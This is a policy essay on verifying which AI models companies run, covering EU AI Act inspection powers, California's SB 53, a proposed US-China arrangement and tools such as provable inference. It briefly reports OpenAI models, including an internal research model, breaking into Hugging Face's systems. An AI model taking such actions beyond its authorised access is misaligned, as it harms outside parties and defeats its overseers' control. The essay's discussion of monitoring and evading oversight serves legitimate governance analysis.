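The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, which is the nearest thing in current law to a register of frontier models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can do this through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

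On paper, these powers could support tests of three of the four claims. API access would allow fingerprinting, though replaying logged answers would test the output claim much better if the company had kept suitable logs. The training claim could be compared with the company's technical documents. To test the file claim, the Commission would have to establish that "technical means" include hashing the weights on the company's own servers. The completeness claim is largely untestable because Article 92 concerns a particular model, and the Commission must know a model exists before it can ask to see it.

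Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume this exemption covers models they use only internally. She opens with the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

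That case makes the exemption for internal use harder to claim, since the exemption depends partly on whether the use affects people's rights. An internal model that breaks into another company's systems has plainly had effects outside the laboratory. It is less clear that such an accident would bring every research model under the Act before an accident happens, which is when an inspector would need access.

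Who can check an internal model may also depend on its ancestry. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so if model A is on sale in Europe, an unreleased descendant of A is arguably covered already. A distilled successor with fresh weights, or an unrelated new model, begins with its own training run, so the company could argue that it is a separate model that never reached the market. If that argument succeeds, the Commission's powers are weakest over the successors that are also hardest to link to A through tests of descent.

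### What must companies tell California?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly mentions internal use of models. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

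SB 53 does not require the company to list its internal models, register their weights or let anyone examine them. A verifier cannot test any of the four claims from a summary of a risk assessment. The law may still help a verifier indirectly, because it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. An employee may be the person most likely to know about an undeclared model. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, though being caught in a lie could hurt a company far more than the fine would.

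### Between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to talks on AI, but neither government has announced an arrangement for checking which models the other's laboratories run. Intelligence work is currently the only way either government could test any of the four claims at the other's facilities.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what a limited agreement might contain. Both states would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it started. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat could ask for managed access to the site. Daley offers this as a deliberately demanding test case, but it covers less than an agreement on automated research would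 need to. It addresses the completeness claim only for large training runs. Laboratories would not have to declare fine-tunes below the threshold or internal use of models they had already trained.

| Arrangement | File claim | Output claim | Training claim | Completeness claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Possible if the company lets evaluators hash weights | Fingerprints, where METR has API access | Comparison of records and interviews | Company's own compute figures |
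| EU AI Act | Possible if access extends to weights | Fingerprints or replay | Documents, perhaps with experts' checks | Not for unknown models |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | Only through whistleblowers |
| United States and China | No | No | No | No |

### Which parts have run on real hardware?

Even for a government with full legal access, the technical tools are at very different stages of development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running, which the summary judges technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful. A company can use such a proof to detect tampering by its own staff, so it has a reason to pay for developing one before any treaty exists. The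 summary describes evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future research.

Methods for proving which model produced an answer have advanced quickly since that meeting. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype built with outside researchers. The provider commits to a model once, then produces a zero-knowledge proof that a given response came from it. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, almost as many as A. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 with help from ordinary processors handles about 110 tokens a second. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and checking the proof of a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds.

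Proving every answer would still take about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add only about 7 to 9%. One H100 could prove a daily sample of 3,000 Maverick answers of 600 tokens each, or 1.8 million tokens, in about four and a half hours. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while A uses all 405 billion. If proving time grows in proportion to the parameters used, the same sample from A would occupy about five H100s around the clock.

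FlashProve has two limitations as a tool for inspectors. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. A proof also covers only the responses submitted for proving, which leaves the completeness claim unproven.

The table sorts the main checks by the furthest test published so far.

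| Stage | Check | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Real hardware, large models | Proving answers | A 400-billion-parameter model on one H100 |
| | Reproducing answers exactly | Large mixture-of-experts models, on matching chips |
| | Fingerprinting answers | Commercial services |
| Real hardware, small scale | Scoring re-run answers with DiFR | Models with up to 30 billion parameters |
| | Filling the memory | A Raspberry Pi, plus speed measurements on an H200 server |
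| | Replaying training | Complete training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model |
| | Testing what checkpoints memorised | Training of a 124-million-parameter model, plus a billion-parameter one trained by others |
| Simulation or paper | Gateway at the edge of a data centre | Software simulation |
| | Guarded room with rival computers | Design only |
| | Zero-knowledge proof of a frontier training run | Design and cost estimates |

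Chips with attestation features are already on sale, but the AViD summary describes current versions as generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

Most of these experiments tested a single method under conditions the researchers chose. Two projects are meant to address these limits. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that will combine network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. If it works, it would combine evidence that the prover cannot select with a test of which model produced that evidence. The company is also working separately on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. The same post describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team attacks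 the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Such testing seems more informative than another accuracy figure from honest hardware, because a verifier needs to know what happens when the operator tries to cheat.

A working rack would still be a long way from a facility with 100,000 chips. In their survey of verification mechanisms, Scher and Thiergart judged many of the ideal solutions not yet feasible, but argued that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace missing technology. If they are right, how soon an agreement could start depends heavily on how much intrusion the two sides will accept.

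### Is imperfect verification enough?

Daley doubts that better tools will settle that question. In early 1963, during talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also an opportunity for espionage. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could tolerate, rather than technical calculations. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks.

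Daley argues that, for AI, the familiar problems make one another worse. More access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Restricting access to protect those secrets leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents can use to demand further checks. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them use the same records to infer information the other side never agreed to reveal.

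The usual reply is that an agreement does not need certainty, because a covert adversary will not cheat if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and five were secret nuclear tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. To deter the tests, the penalty would have to be about 3.6 times the gain with three inspections, or 1.8 times with seven. Three inspections could therefore be enough to deter testing if the penalty were severe.

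Combining several weak checks can also raise the chance of exposing a violation. Amodo expects technical methods to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. If three independent sources each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, there would be a 66% chance that at least one exposed it. But the checks may not be independent. A laboratory that moves its secret model to an undeclared building defeats the hashes, the taps and the memory wipes at once, leaving only intelligence and whistleblowers.

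The reply is convincing for violations that bring a modest advantage, such as starting to use a new model a few weeks early. Zero-knowledge proofs also weaken Daley's trade-off for the output claim, because they let a verifier check an answer without seeing the weights. They help much less with the completeness claim, where the evidence comes from a facility's traffic, power and memory, and proving a negative is hardest.

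Early warning requires faster detection than deterrence does. If a verifier has a 2% chance each day of noticing a forbidden model, it has a 25% chance of doing so within the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new model to help build successors, and an 84% chance within 90 days. Discovery after the waiting period can still help deter violations, because an inspector can find the violation in old committed records and the violator can still be punished. But a state that wants warning of a rival's progress gains little if the discovery comes after the successor has done its work.

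Late discovery also fails to deter if the successor has already given its owner enough of a lead to escape punishment. Daley's case for monitoring assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last. A state that expects a small lead to last has little reason to accept inspectors, and more accurate instruments would not change that.
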